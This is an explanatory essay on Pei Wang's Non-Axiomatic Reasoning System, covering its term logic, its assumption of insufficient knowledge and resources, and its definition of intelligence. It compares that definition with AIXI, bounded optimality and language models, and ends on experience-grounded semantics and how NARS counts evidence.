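# Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) and reasoning under insufficient knowledge and resources

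## What NARS is and the ideas it starts from

The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) is computer scientist Pei Wang's design for a general-purpose thinking machine, which would deal with problems in many domains, including ones its designers did not foresee. Researchers call this aim artificial general intelligence (AGI). Wang's doctoral thesis, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System* (1995), gave the first full account of the design, and he is still developing it at Temple University in Philadelphia.

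Work on NARS has produced a theory of intelligence, a formal model that makes the theory precise, and several computer programs that run all or part of the model. The theory, summarized in *A Logical Model of Intelligence* (Wang, 2025), is that intelligence is the ability to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. The formal model is a reasoning system, and most of what is unusual about NARS is how it differs from earlier ones. A few ideas from logic make those differences easier to follow.

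### Reasoning systems

A reasoning system is a program that stores sentences and derives new sentences from them by rules. In his thesis, Wang gives it five parts:

- a formal language, with an exact grammar, in which the system takes its input and stores what it knows;
- a semantics, which is a theory of what the words mean and of what makes a sentence true;
- a set of inference rules, each of which fixes what conclusion follows from premises of a given form;
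- a memory, which holds the sentences and the open questions;
- a control mechanism, which picks the premises and the rule for the next step and manages time and storage space.

The logic of a reasoning system consists of its language, semantics and rules, and its control part consists of its memory and control mechanism. In NARS, the logic is Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL), which uses a formal language called Narsese, and the control part divides processing time among the tasks the system has at the moment.

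When the program runs, it repeats a short cycle. The control mechanism selects premises from memory, a rule turns them into a conclusion, and the conclusion goes back into memory, where it can serve as a premise later. The logic determines which conclusions are legitimate, but not which legitimate step to take next. A system with a few hundred beliefs about birds could correctly derive thousands of further sentences, nearly all of them useless for the question at hand, so a machine with limited time needs a mechanism for choosing which ones to derive.

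*Reasoning System and Logic*, a set of Temple University course notes on AGI, compares reasoning systems with dynamical and computational systems. In a dynamical system, the state is a point in a space of many dimensions, and equations move the point. In a computational system, the state is a data structure, and an algorithm changes it instruction by instruction. According to the notes, all three have equivalent power in principle, but reasoning systems are more convenient because sentences can describe any domain, a designer can justify each inference step by itself, and the order of the steps can vary with the situation. Wang writes in his thesis that being a reasoning system is neither necessary nor sufficient for being intelligent. He also had a tactical reason for choosing reasoning systems. Most research on them rested on assumptions directly opposed to his own, so the effects of changing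 those assumptions would show most clearly there.

### Axioms and why they suit mathematics

An axiom is a sentence that a system accepts as true without proof and never retracts. The system derives theorems from its axioms using truth-preserving rules, which cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so the theorems are as certain as the axioms.

Wang's thesis describes the ideal version of such a system, which he traces to Leibniz, Boole and Hilbert. All the knowledge the system needs is in its axioms from the beginning, and the axioms are true and will remain true. The rules are sound and complete, so they give a correct answer to every valid question. The memory has room for all the axioms and intermediate results. An algorithm can carry out any required inference fast enough to meet any deadline.

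These are sensible idealizations for theorem proving. A mathematician stipulates the axioms of a theory, so no later observation can refute them within that theory. A proof that took ten years to find is worth as much as one that took a minute, and Wang points out that in mathematical logic, the resources an inference uses don't matter as long as they are finite.

The same idealizations cause trouble outside mathematics. Suppose a system has "all birds fly" as an axiom and then learns that penguins are birds that do not fly. It now holds a contradiction, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. A classical system cannot fix this by weakening its belief about birds, because it keeps no record of how well supported each sentence is. The Temple University notes list many such difficulties, including vagueness, ignorance, how to justify generalizing from examples, and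 combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possible derivations grows too fast for any search to cover.

AI researchers have mostly responded by repairing classical logic. Nonmonotonic logics, for example, allow a system to withdraw a conclusion when new information arrives, and probabilistic logics replace plain truth and falsity with degrees. The notes call the results "semi-axiomatic" because each changes some properties of the ideal system and keeps the others. Wang argues that the difficulties have a common origin, because logicians developed mathematical logic as a foundation for mathematics and never meant it as a model of reasoning in general. If that is right, it makes sense to change all the properties together. But this is a bet on a research strategy, and the notes offer it only as "one attractive possibility". The repaired logics keep much of the exactness of classical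 logic, which is an advantage where a problem allows it.

Despite the name "non-axiomatic", some parts of NARS are fixed. The inference rules belong to the design, and experience does not alter them. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026), a paper on the logic, restricts the ban on permanent axioms to "object-level knowledge", meaning the system's beliefs about its world. Even the formulas NARS uses to weigh evidence rest on assumptions that its designer adopted on conceptual grounds, according to *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024), which compares NARS with a related system called Probabilistic Logic Networks.

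In *The Role of Copulas in Reasoning*, Wang (2023) treats a system as axiomatic if any of the knowledge in it serves as its standard of truth. A database is therefore axiomatic if no input can overturn its "facts" or "ground truth", even if nobody calls them axioms. In NARS, new evidence can change any belief that comes from experience.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

If beliefs can be wrong, truth-preserving rules are much less appealing, and forms of inference that mathematicians don't use become important. One example with three terms (robins, birds and flyers) illustrates these forms.

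| Form of inference | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Birds are flyers. Robins are birds. | Robins are flyers. |
| Induction | Robins are flyers. Robins are birds. | Birds are flyers. |
| Abduction | Birds are flyers. Robins are flyers. | Robins are birds. |

Deduction applies a general rule to a case, while induction goes from a case to a general rule. Abduction proposes an explanation, such as that robins are birds, which would explain why they fly. Every row uses the same three sentences in different roles. Wang takes this arrangement from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who obtained induction and abduction by swapping the conclusion of a deduction with one of its premises.

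By the classical standard, only deduction is valid. Abduction can lead from "birds are flyers" and "bats are flyers" to the false conclusion that bats are birds. Induction can lead from "bats are flyers" and "bats are mammals" to the conclusion that mammals are flyers, though most mammals don't fly.

However, deduction is only as reliable as its premises. "Birds are flyers" is a good belief for everyday purposes, but it has exceptions. If we replace robins with penguins, the deduction yields a falsehood too. The premise is false and the rule is still valid, but that is little help to a system whose beliefs nearly all have exceptions, because it cannot wait for exceptionless premises before it starts to reason.

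Wang therefore replaces this standard with one under which an inference rule is valid if its conclusion correctly summarizes the evidence that the premises provide. Flying robins provide a little evidence that birds fly, so the system can validly draw that conclusion as long as it records how little evidence supports it. NAL records this with a pair of numbers attached to each statement. Under this standard, Wang can justify deduction, induction and abduction in the same way.

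### Term logic and predicate logic

The exchange of premises and conclusion works because all three sentences have the same build: a subject, a linking word and a predicate. Logicians call the linking word a copula, and a logic that consists of such sentences is a term logic. Aristotle's syllogisms are the best-known example. In Narsese, "robins are birds" becomes:

robin → bird

The arrow is the inheritance copula, and Wang (2010), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification*, reads it roughly as "is a kind of".

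Most logicians today use predicate logic instead. Aristotle's logic held first place until Gottlob Frege introduced the modern alternative, as Sommers, in *Natural Language and Everyday Reasoning*, recounts. In predicate logic, the same sentence becomes:

∀x (Robin(x) → Bird(x))

This reads "for every thing x, if x is a robin, then x is a bird". The arrow here means "if ... then" and connects two statements about x, whereas the Narsese arrow, which looks the same, connects two terms.

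In a term logic, "bird" can be the predicate of one sentence (robin → bird) and the subject of another (bird → flyer). In predicate logic, "Bird" is always a predicate and applies only to individuals, such as a particular robin.

The inference rules also differ, and this difference matters more for NARS. Classical rules depend on whether statements are true or false, not on what they are about. As a result, "if robins are fish, then Paris is in France" counts as true because its second half is true. Logicians call such cases paradoxes of implication. They cannot arise from the syllogistic rules of a term logic, where two premises must share a term before any conclusion follows. In the deduction above, the shared term is "bird", which connects robins with flying. Wang argues that requiring a shared term keeps conclusions relevant to their premises. The requirement also has a practical use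 in NARS, which groups beliefs by the terms they contain, so that a belief about birds is stored with other beliefs that might combine with it.

The standard objection to term logic is that it cannot express enough. "Anna is taller than Ben" is easy to write in predicate logic, as Taller(Anna, Ben), but Aristotle's logic has no obvious place for a relation between two people. Wang's solution is to make the pair into a single compound subject:

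(Anna × Ben) → taller-than

In other words, the pair of Anna and Ben, in that order, is a case of the taller-than relation. The English is clumsy, but the sentence keeps its subject, copula and predicate, and the same rules can process it. Wang also points to Sommers's Term Functor Logic, which keeps copulas and is as capable as standard predicate logic. The objection therefore applies more to Aristotle's version of term logic than to term logic in general.

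Wang accepts that predicate logic's format suits mathematical knowledge better, and he regards predicate logic as serving a different type of reasoning. Narsese resembles simple English, but *Non-Axiomatic Term Logic* (2022), which proposes a separate logic inspired by NAL, notes that Wang designed NAL for general-purpose reasoning and did not focus on representing the meaning of natural language.

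### Probability and the problem of where to start

The best-known way of reasoning with uncertain beliefs is probability theory, in which a number from 0 to 1 measures how likely a statement is. Bayesian updating starts with a prior probability for each competing hypothesis, multiplies it by the probability of a new observation if that hypothesis is true, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

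NARS also revises its beliefs numerically, but without prior probabilities. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* presents this as a central motive of the design, since the system should generalize from its experience without assuming a probability distribution beforehand. Before it has any evidence about robins, NARS has no estimate of what proportion of them fly, not even a default of one half.

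A system might have information about twenty robins, a single report that penguins cannot fly, and one second to predict whether an unfamiliar bird will leave through an open window. No axiom covers the case, and the system has no time to consult every belief that might be relevant. Wang holds that some predictions are still better justified than others, which could not be so if only truth-preserving inference were valid. He argues that people reason under such conditions all the time, and that our existence suggests the way we do it is not completely irrational. Our survival is weak evidence for any particular set of rules and cannot show that the rules of NAL are the right ones, but it does make it reasonable to look for good rules. NARS is meant to answer the question of which rules a system should use to reason well when what it knows may be wrong and time is short.

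## Intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang calls the condition of having too little knowledge and time the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR). He builds it into both the design of NARS and his definition of intelligence. He defends that definition most systematically in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which drew several published commentaries.

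Whether a system's knowledge and resources are sufficient depends on the problem. Its knowledge is sufficient if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and its resources are sufficient if it has the time and memory the procedure needs. A pocket calculator has both for multiplication, but nobody has both for choosing a career.

### Finite, real-time and open

Wang breaks AIKR down into three requirements:

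- *Finite.* The system's speed and storage are roughly constant over any period, and the system has to manage them itself.
- *Real-time.* New tasks can arrive at any moment, including while the system is busy, and every task comes with some time pressure, so a correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late.
- *Open.* The system accepts any content that its input language can express, even if the content contradicts its beliefs or asks for something it has no skill for.

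A navigation program that plans car journeys can violate all three requirements. Like any program, it runs on a finite computer, but its design does not account for this limit if it compares every possible route and relies on the computer finishing, without managing its resources. It violates the real-time requirement if it cannot take a new request until it has finished the current one, or cannot give a rough answer to a driver approaching a junction. It violates openness if its only inputs are a starting point and a destination. A driver who has just seen a collapsed bridge cannot tell the program about it, and even if she could, the program would have no way to weigh her report against its map.

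Programmers can fix the first two faults with well-known techniques, but openness is harder to achieve. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022), a proposal for testing general-purpose systems, takes openness to mean that nobody should specify the content of the tasks before the system exists. If a programmer adds a button for reporting collapsed bridges, the program still can't take in problems the programmer didn't foresee, such as ferry strikes or carsick passengers.

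AIKR describes a system's overall situation and allows for some easy tasks. Wang argues that a system can solve a problem even though its knowledge and resources were insufficient when it started, in the sense that it had no procedure it could rely on. In his 2025 introduction to NARS, he adds that they remain insufficient after the system gives a solution, because more evidence or processing time might still change it.

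### Pure-axiomatic, semi-axiomatic and non-axiomatic systems

In his thesis, Wang uses the same assumption to sort reasoning systems into three kinds, according to what their designers take for granted.

The designers of a pure-axiomatic system, such as a theorem prover for Euclidean geometry, assume that knowledge and resources are both sufficient.

The repaired versions of classical logic are semi-axiomatic, because their designers assume that knowledge and resources are insufficient in some respects but sufficient in others. For example, a diagnostic program might store a fixed list of diseases and symptoms, with fixed probabilities connecting them. It handles uncertainty about the patient well, updating its estimate of what is wrong after each new symptom. But it treats the list and the probabilities as given, so it cannot consider a disease that nobody had described when the programmers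 wrote the list.

In a non-axiomatic system, such as Wang's NARS, knowledge and resources are insufficient in every respect. If NARS worked on the same diagnoses, it could accept the name of a new disease as a new term, form weak beliefs from the first few cases, and give its best answer so far when the doctor needs one.

Most practical AI systems that reason with uncertainty are semi-axiomatic in this sense. They can still be useful, and a hospital may have good reasons to prefer a fixed list that specialists have checked. Wang himself considers NARS the wrong choice wherever a designer already has an efficient solution.

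### The definition and the argument for it

Researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is. According to Wang, the survey *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Monett and Lewis, 2018) identified hundreds of definitions. He doesn't claim that one of them is correct. A dictionary definition describes how people use a word, whereas a working definition sets the goal of a research project, and some working definitions are better choices than others. Wang judges the candidates by four criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew up for the concept of probability: similarity to common usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. The criteria often conflict, and Wang admits that researchers weigh them subjectively.

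Wang groups definitions of intelligence by which aspect of the human mind a machine is supposed to reproduce. The examples and difficulties below follow his *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction to the field that he last updated in February 2026.

| Aspect to reproduce | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the brain | Hierarchical Temporal Memory | Some biological details may be unnecessary |
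| Behavior | Turing Test, ChatGPT | Some human behavior depends on psychological and social factors that a machine need not share |
| Capability, meaning the problems it solves | IBM Watson, AlphaGo | No set of problems defines intelligence, and special-purpose solutions lack flexibility |
| Cognitive functions, such as learning and planning | Soar | Techniques developed for separate functions are hard to combine |
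| Principle, meaning a general form of rationality | AIXI, NARS | One theory may not explain so many phenomena |

Wang disagrees with the many researchers who think these approaches lead to the same goal or are parts of one whole. He thinks each aspect calls for different design decisions, and progress on one need not bring progress on another. For instance, an exact simulation of a brain would not reproduce a person's behavior without that person's body and experience.

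Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment when its knowledge and resources are insufficient, which belongs in the last row. The wording dates from his 1995 thesis, and he has since published a book in Chinese whose title translates as *Intelligence Theory: The Logic of Adaptation*.

Adaptation here means using past experience to predict the future, and using limited resources to meet unlimited demands. It happens within a single system's lifetime, unlike evolution, in which changes arise independently of experience and selection then keeps some of them. Adaptation is an attempt and may fail. Whether an adjustment is adaptive depends on the experience that led to it, not on what happens next. A commuter who leaves home early after a week of traffic jams has adapted, even if the roadworks that caused them ended overnight and she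 arrives half an hour too soon.

The argument for putting AIKR into the definition has three steps.

**Every real mind works under these limits.** In computer science, solving a problem means defining it as a mapping from inputs to outputs, finding an algorithm for it, and running the algorithm. This fails if the problem is not well defined, nobody has an algorithm for it, or the algorithm needs too many resources. People constantly meet all three obstacles and still manage reasonably well, and Wang suggests that this ability is what we mean by intelligence. Psychologists seldom include the limits in their definitions because they compare humans with one another, and all humans share them, but the limits are worth mentioning when we compare humans with computers.

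**A design that assumes sufficient knowledge and resources has to be rebuilt to work without them.** Patching is not enough because the changes replace most of the original system. If any belief can turn out to be false, the designer has to replace the truth-preserving rules and the account of truth behind them. If new tasks keep arriving, the system cannot work through each one to its logical end, so it has to divide its time among them. Its conclusions then depend on what else it was doing, and it may answer the same question differently on different days.

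A theory of intelligence should therefore start from AIKR and derive the logic, memory and control mechanism from it.

Wang's argument depends mostly on the claim about rebuilding, which is also the easiest to doubt. Physicists routinely begin with frictionless motion and add friction later. Many successful AI programs approximate an ideal method that would take too much computation to run in full. Wang can point out that AI researchers have had great trouble combining components that rest on incompatible assumptions, but this shows only that some repairs are difficult. Someone could also agree that a designer should start from limited knowledge and resources without making those limits part of the definition of intelligence.

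### Relative rationality

Under AIKR, no system can guarantee that a solution is correct or optimal. Even a prediction well supported by evidence may fail, because the future may differ from the past. A system short of time also has to skip some considerations it knows are relevant, and any of them might have led to a better answer.

Wang therefore uses a standard he calls relative rationality. A conclusion is rational if it is the best the system could reach with the knowledge and resources it had at the time. Wang does not judge conclusions against an objective reality or current human opinion.

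Suppose a bridge collapses at 7:55, and at 8:00 a navigation program sends a driver toward it because no report has come in. This advice is rational. If a report arrives at 8:10 and the program gives the same advice at 8:15, the advice is probably irrational. The case is harder if the report came in at 7:58 among two hundred other messages and the driver needed an answer before the program could read them all. Ignorance is an excuse under ordinary standards of rationality. Relative rationality also allows for a lack of time to use stored information, but only if the program's experience gave it good reason to read other messages first.

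Wang applies the same standard to human errors. He claims that NARS reproduces several well-known human biases and that they are inevitable when a system adapts under AIKR. Psychologists classified these biases as mistakes by comparing people's reasoning with classical logic and probability theory, neither of which accounts for the time and resources that reasoning requires.

This standard risks excusing too much, because almost any bad answer could be blamed on a lack of time unless we have an independent way to tell what the system could have done better. NARS has one for individual inference steps, since each rule comes with its own justification, but for choosing what to think about next it has only the system's past experience of which choices were useful.

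### Bounded rationality and bounded optimality

The economist Herbert Simon popularized the idea that human reasoning is limited, which he called bounded rationality. In his account, people make decisions without looking infinitely far ahead or connecting each problem with every other problem in the world. Wang acknowledges Simon's influence but thinks "bounded" is too weak. Limited resources can still be enough for some problems, so a system could fit Simon's description by accepting only tasks it can already handle. Under AIKR, a system can't do this because it has to take whatever tasks come. Simon also used bounded rationality mainly to explain human behavior. The AI programs he worked on, such as the General Problem Solver, did not run in real time and did not learn or revise the heuristics that guided their searches.

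The computer scientist Stuart Russell went further and gave limited rationality a mathematical form. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, which he wrote with Devika Subramanian, distinguishes four notions:

- perfect rationality, where the agent always takes the action with the best expected result;
- calculative rationality, where it would eventually compute that action, perhaps long after it was needed;
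- metalevel rationality, where it also chooses its computations well;
- bounded optimality, where it behaves as well as its computational resources allow.

Metalevel rationality requires deciding what to compute, which also takes time and is often harder than the original problem. Bounded optimality avoids this regress by having the designer choose the best program for a given machine and kind of environment, rather than the best action or sequence of computations. A chess program can be bounded optimal and still make moves that a perfect player would avoid.

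Wang objects that NARS cannot select one program from a given set. It has to assemble a new process for each problem, under time pressure it cannot predict. Computational complexity theory does not apply to these processes, because it measures the resources an algorithm needs over a whole class of problems and the processes don't exactly repeat.

This objection works against treating NARS as a collection of problem-solving programs, but NARS as a whole is also a program. Russell could ask whether a different program would do better on the same hardware over a lifetime of tasks. To answer, we would have to say which environments count and how likely they are, and under AIKR the system cannot assume this in advance. Wang thus gives up the chance to prove that his design is the best, which bounded optimality offers at least in principle.

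### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

AIXI is a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent, due to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It goes with a measure of intelligence that he developed with Shane Legg. Their informal definition is that intelligence measures how well an agent can achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and the formal version is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

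Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's has about a thousandth of the weight.

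AIXI is the agent with the highest score. Before every action, it considers all programs that could have produced its observations and gives the shorter ones more weight. It then works out the expected reward of every course of action and takes the first step of the best one. No computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an output.

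Like NARS, AIXI starts out ignorant of its environment and learns about it, but it never runs out of time or memory. By Wang's definition it is therefore not intelligent, since it does not face the conditions under which intelligence is needed. He also appeals to common usage, since people don't normally consider it intelligent to go through every possibility and pick the best, which in his view is basically what AIXI does.

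Legg and Hutter anticipated the complaint about resources. In a passage that Wang quotes, they call adding resource limits to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong", because we don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has an explicit or implicit time limit. Ordinary usage partly supports both sides. We call a quick thinker intelligent, but we don't call a slow computer more intelligent than a fast one for reaching the same answer on worse hardware.

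Hutter's more practical answer is AIXItl, a computable version that considers only programs up to length l that run for at most time t per step. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, if any program within these limits outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will too, in the same time up to a constant factor that is "unfortunately very large". The factor grows roughly as 2^l, so for programs of only a hundred bits it is already about 10^30. AIXItl shows that the ideal has a finite counterpart, but it also illustrates what Wang means by patching, because its designer fixes the limits in advance and then assumes that the machine has enough time to work within them.

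Others defend AIXI as a limit rather than a blueprint. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), also by Hutter, compares it with perfect play in chess, which programs can approach without reaching. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence but concedes that a significant gap remains between the theory and AI practice. A limit can be useful even if no machine can reach it, and engineers learn a lot from the maximum efficiency of a heat engine. But the limit has to help a designer see what to improve, and Wang objects that AIXI offers little guidance to someone whose main difficulty is a shortage of time.

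One of Wang's criticisms of AIXI, that an agent's actions change its rewards but cannot change the environment, seems to me mistaken as he words it. The environments in Hutter's theory can respond to everything the agent has done, and *From AGI to ASI* points out that they include changing environments that contain other intelligent beings. Only the program that governs the environment stays fixed. Wang has a better point when he says that a description of the world in physics is not the world itself, and that a system with limited resources needs generalizations that are not exactly equivalent to one another.

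The measure also has a problem, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In this theory, choosing a language means choosing a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) cites a result that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only if it and the measure use the same machine. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) states that, as a consequence, the right choice of machine can make any software agent optimal. Wang admires the exactness of the Legg–Hutter definition, but the definition is less exact than it looks until someone justifies the choice of machine.

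Wang says that NARS and AIXI address different problems, both connected with the word "intelligence", and he doesn't call Legg and Hutter's definition wrong. The two views differ on machines far beyond human ability. On the Legg–Hutter scale, there may be a great deal of room between humans and AIXI. If intelligence is a set of principles, as Wang holds, a machine that follows them may solve many more problems than we can, but there is no higher kind of intelligence. He infers that we could still comprehend such machines, because we would already understand the principles. This doesn't follow, because we could understand exactly how a machine learns and still be unable to follow what it has learned.

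### From calculators to language models

Applying the definition to particular cases shows where it is clear and where it needs interpretation.

A pocket calculator has no intelligence, because it has sufficient knowledge and resources for everything it accepts and doesn't change with use. Wang regards a fixed ability of this kind as the opposite of intelligence, and calls it computation in machines and instinct in animals. He thinks instinct is usually simpler and more efficient in a stable environment, and that neither instinct nor intelligence works in a chaotic one. Intelligence is useful in between, where things change but not too fast.

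An ordinary thermostat reacts to its environment but doesn't adapt in Wang's sense, since it responds to 17 degrees today exactly as it did last winter. A thermostat that learns when a family gets up does adapt, but it accepts only temperatures and times as input, so it doesn't satisfy AIKR.

A chess program has insufficient resources for perfect play, because it cannot search the whole game and must move before its clock runs out. But its designers gave it the complete rules, and it never has to handle a new kind of piece or a question about something other than chess. If it stops learning after release, it also fails the adaptation requirement, however well it plays.

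A newborn easily meets Wang's definition of intelligence, although it can do almost nothing that we would normally call intelligent. Its resources are finite, it has to respond in real time, and it learns from whatever happens to it. Adults have far more skills, mostly because of experience. Wang wants NARS to start the same way, with few built-in skills and the potential to acquire many.

Language models are the hardest case. Training adjusts a neural network's numerical weights, which then usually stay fixed while people use the model. In *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?*, an article from after GPT-4's release in March 2023, Wang argues that such models differ fundamentally from intelligent systems. In his view, they reproduce how people use language, so "ChatGPT thinks" means "people think". An intelligent system would use language for its own purposes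 and speak from its own point of view. He allows that NARS might use a language model as a source of knowledge and as an interface, without fully trusting it.

Wang also argues in the article that ChatGPT doesn't really reason. "A is C" follows from "A is B" and "B is C" whatever the letters stand for, but ChatGPT reasoned well on some subjects and badly on others, depending on how much training data it had. Uneven performance alone doesn't show that it isn't reasoning, though, because people's performance also varies with the subject. In the Wason selection task, where people choose which cards to turn over to test an "if ... then" rule, most fail with letters and numbers, but many more succeed when the rule concerns something familiar, such as a legal drinking age.

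*Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning* (2025), the slides of a talk, contains a more careful version. Wang notes that a new model usually fixes some of the failures of earlier ones, so he looks for a limit that doesn't depend on particular failures. He distinguishes an inference rule from a belief of the form "if P, then Q". A rule is built into the system and applies automatically, while a belief comes from experience and the system has to decide to apply it. Wang claims that language models can acquire rules only as beliefs of this kind. In his view, they solve many reasoning problems without a reasoning mechanism in the traditional sense, which makes their answers hard to justify or rely on. Better test scores would not refute this claim, because it is about how the models work inside, but the slides don't provide evidence from inside a model.

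Neither text discusses in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from what a user writes, without any change to its weights. For example, a user can invent a word, give three examples and then ask the model to use it. The model's designers did not foresee this task, and its later behavior depends on its earlier experience. This looks like adaptation if the system is the model together with its context and its lifetime is the length of the conversation, but if the system is only the weights, it has learned nothing and starts the next conversation unchanged. Wang's definition doesn't specify which of these counts as the system. His requirement that a system manage its own resources and accept new tasks while it is busy applies more to the software around a language model than to the model itself.

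In the 2026 version of his online introduction, Wang relates the disagreement to the word "general". People who see language models as the path to AGI want a machine that can solve every problem humans can solve. AIXI is meant to solve every computable problem. NARS is meant to *try* every problem it can represent, with no guarantee of success. Wang reports that critics call this goal vague and say the resulting system is unlike humans in behavior and capabilities.

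### Does competence count?

The most serious objection to Wang's definition is that if intelligence lies in the attempt to adapt, a system could be intelligent and bad at everything. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) raise a mild form of this objection in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, one of the commentaries on Wang's article. They agree that Wang captures many key components of intelligence but think success at tasks should play a slightly larger role. We call human experts intelligent partly because they succeed, and we judge animals similarly. A bee, for example, navigates robustly, although it rarely lacks the resources to do so. The change would also bring the definition closer to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error to obtain rewards.

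Wang's definition also seems to imply that an action stops counting as intelligent once it no longer requires adaptation. A surgeon's first hundred operations would then show more intelligence than her thousandth, which she performs better. Wang objects to definitions on which a problem stops needing intelligence once a computer has solved it, but his own seems to have the same effect on skills that a system has mastered. His best defence is that AIKR applies to the whole system and not to each task, so the surgeon remains intelligent because she could still deal with an unexpected bleed.

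The other commentators mostly wanted to adjust the definition. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang defines intelligence but not artificial intelligence, and Rapaport offers his own definition. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, calls the article thoughtful but regards it as an argument for one particular definition and the research project that goes with it. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, keeps Wang's formula and adds a qualification.

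Wang already answered the demand for competence in his 2019 article, where he separates skill from the ability to acquire skills. He argues that intelligence tests work for humans because people are born with similar problem-solving abilities, so those who solve more problems must have learned better. This inference fails for computers because programmers can build a system that does very well on an IQ test but cannot do or learn anything else. The AI researcher François Chollet similarly defines intelligence by the ability to generalize and acquire new skills.

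This is a good reason not to equate intelligence with a list of solved problems, but success still matters. Wang says that one system can be more intelligent than another by adapting more efficiently. If two systems have the same hardware and the same experience, and one keeps making better predictions, we would naturally conclude from those results that it adapts more efficiently. A single failure proves little, since the world may have changed. But repeated failure in a fairly stable environment is evidence of poor adaptation if another system with the same experience succeeds there. To compare intelligent systems at all, Wang needs a limited notion of competence, defined as how much a system gains from its experience given the resources it had.

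## Truth as a summary of evidence

NARS stores what it learns from experience as beliefs, each with a pair of numbers that summarizes the evidence for it. Wang's theory of what these beliefs mean and what makes them true is called experience-grounded semantics.

### Meaning and truth

Logicians usually explain meaning by matching a language to a set of objects. If "flower" stands for one object and "pot" for another, "the flower is in the pot" is true if the first object is inside the second. This approach, called model-theoretic semantics, works well in mathematics, because whoever sets up a theory can also say what its symbols stand for. It is less helpful for a machine that has to learn about the world, since the machine has only its own experience to go on and cannot compare a sentence with the objects themselves.

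Wang's *A Show of Two Semantics* illustrates his alternative with the flower and the pot. In NARS, a term means whatever experience has connected with it, such as "plant" and "blossom" for "flower", or "container" and "round" for "pot". Truth also depends on experience, since a statement's truth value, according to Wang's *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, indicates the amount of evidence available for it.

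Meanings therefore change as a system learns, and they differ between systems. A marine biologist and a child who has seen only goldfish mean different things by "fish". In *Grounding the Meaning of Symbols on the System's Experience*, Wang accepts that this makes meaning subjective but denies that it makes it arbitrary. Systems that share an environment and communicate have overlapping experience, so they come to similar opinions.

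One objection is that a system that only connects words with other words is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary. Wang replies that some terms could correspond to sensors or actions without changing the theory. In his online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he argues that older symbolic programs lacked grounding because their behavior hardly depended on their experience, not because they had no body. This answers the charge that NARS manipulates symbols whose meaning only its programmer knows. But a version of NARS that receives only typed sentences still has a very limited concept of a flower.

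Wang's account of truth is harder to accept. A system whose experience was limited to one village might give "the Earth is flat" a very high truth value, and on Wang's theory it would be correct. Most philosophers would call the belief justified but false. Wang (1994), in *From Inheritance Relation to Non-Axiomatic Logic*, argues that in everyday life and empirical science, people decide what is true by comparing it with their experience. This describes well how we find things out, but we also want to say that the belief was false before anyone could have known it was. Wang's truth values cannot express this. The problem matters less for designing a machine than for philosophy, since a machine can act only on the evidence it has.

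Wang also considers whether a system could keep a list of the evidence for each belief instead of a truth value. Such a system would soon run out of space, and it would still need a way to compare evidence of different kinds. A system with limited resources has to summarize its evidence, even though a summary loses information.

### What counts as evidence

Defining truth by experience could be circular, because NARS receives its experience as sentences that already have truth values. Wang avoids this by first defining evidence in a simpler logic, where every inheritance statement is either true or false and the system has time to derive everything that follows. He then uses the idealized experience of this simpler system to explain what truth values in NARS mean.

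In the simpler logic, every term T has an extension and an intension:

E(T) = all terms x for which x → T

I(T) = all terms x for which T → x

The extension of "bird" includes "robin" and "swan", and its intension includes "animal" and "feathered thing". If all swans are birds, then every kind of swan is a kind of bird, and swans have every property that birds have. Wang proves that these conditions are equivalent in general, so S → P holds completely if and only if E(S), the extension of S, is a subset of E(P), and also if and only if I(P), the intension of P, is a subset of I(S).

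Most real statements hold only partly, so NARS measures how far these subset relations hold. The evidence for S → P consists of the terms in the extension of S and in the intension of P.

| Where the evidence comes from | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of S | Those that are also instances of P | Those that are not |
| Properties of P | Those that S also has | Those that S lacks |

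Counting these terms gives the amounts of evidence:

w+ = |E(S) ∩ E(P)| + |I(P) ∩ I(S)|

w− = |E(S) − E(P)| + |I(P) − I(S)|

w = w+ + w−

Suppose a system is evaluating the statement "dolphins are fish" and associates four properties with fish: swimming, fins, gills and cold blood. Dolphins have the first two but not the others, which gives two pieces of positive evidence and two of negative evidence. If the system has also learned that bottlenoses and orcas are dolphins but not fish, that adds two negative pieces, so the positive evidence is w+ = 2 and the total evidence is w = 6. This count leaves out the terms "dolphin" and "fish" themselves, which the formal definition also counts.

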